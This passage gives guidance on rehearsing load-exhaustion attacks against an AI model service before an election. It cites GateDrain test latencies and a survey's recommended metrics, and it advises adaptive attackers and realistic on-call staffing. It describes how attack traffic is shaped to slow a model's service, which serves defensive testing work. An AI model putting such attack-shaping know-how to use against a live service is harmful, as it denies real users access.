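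A rehearsal should send the same amount of attack traffic once from a few accounts and once from many, as in the GateDrain tests. The pattern of arrivals also matters. In those tests, the 99th-percentile delay without an attack ranged from 133 to 757 milliseconds depending on whether requests came at random, at regular intervals or in batches, but under attack it was about 1.7 seconds in every case. A rehearsal with only one pattern could therefore badly misjudge how much delay the attack adds.

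In their survey, Gu and colleagues recommend measuring how much the model slows down, how long other users wait and how many of their requests succeed. The operator should also record how many answers the system cuts off or refuses, how much work piles up, and how long recovery takes after the attack stops. A defence shouldn't count as successful if the service answers quickly only because it has rejected half of its users.

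At least one person on the attacking side should know the defences and adapt the attacks to them, since fixed attacks make defences look better than they are. The reviewers and engineers who would be on duty should also take part, including at night, so that the operator learns before election day if, for example, the reserve model is ready but the only person allowed to switch it on is asleep.
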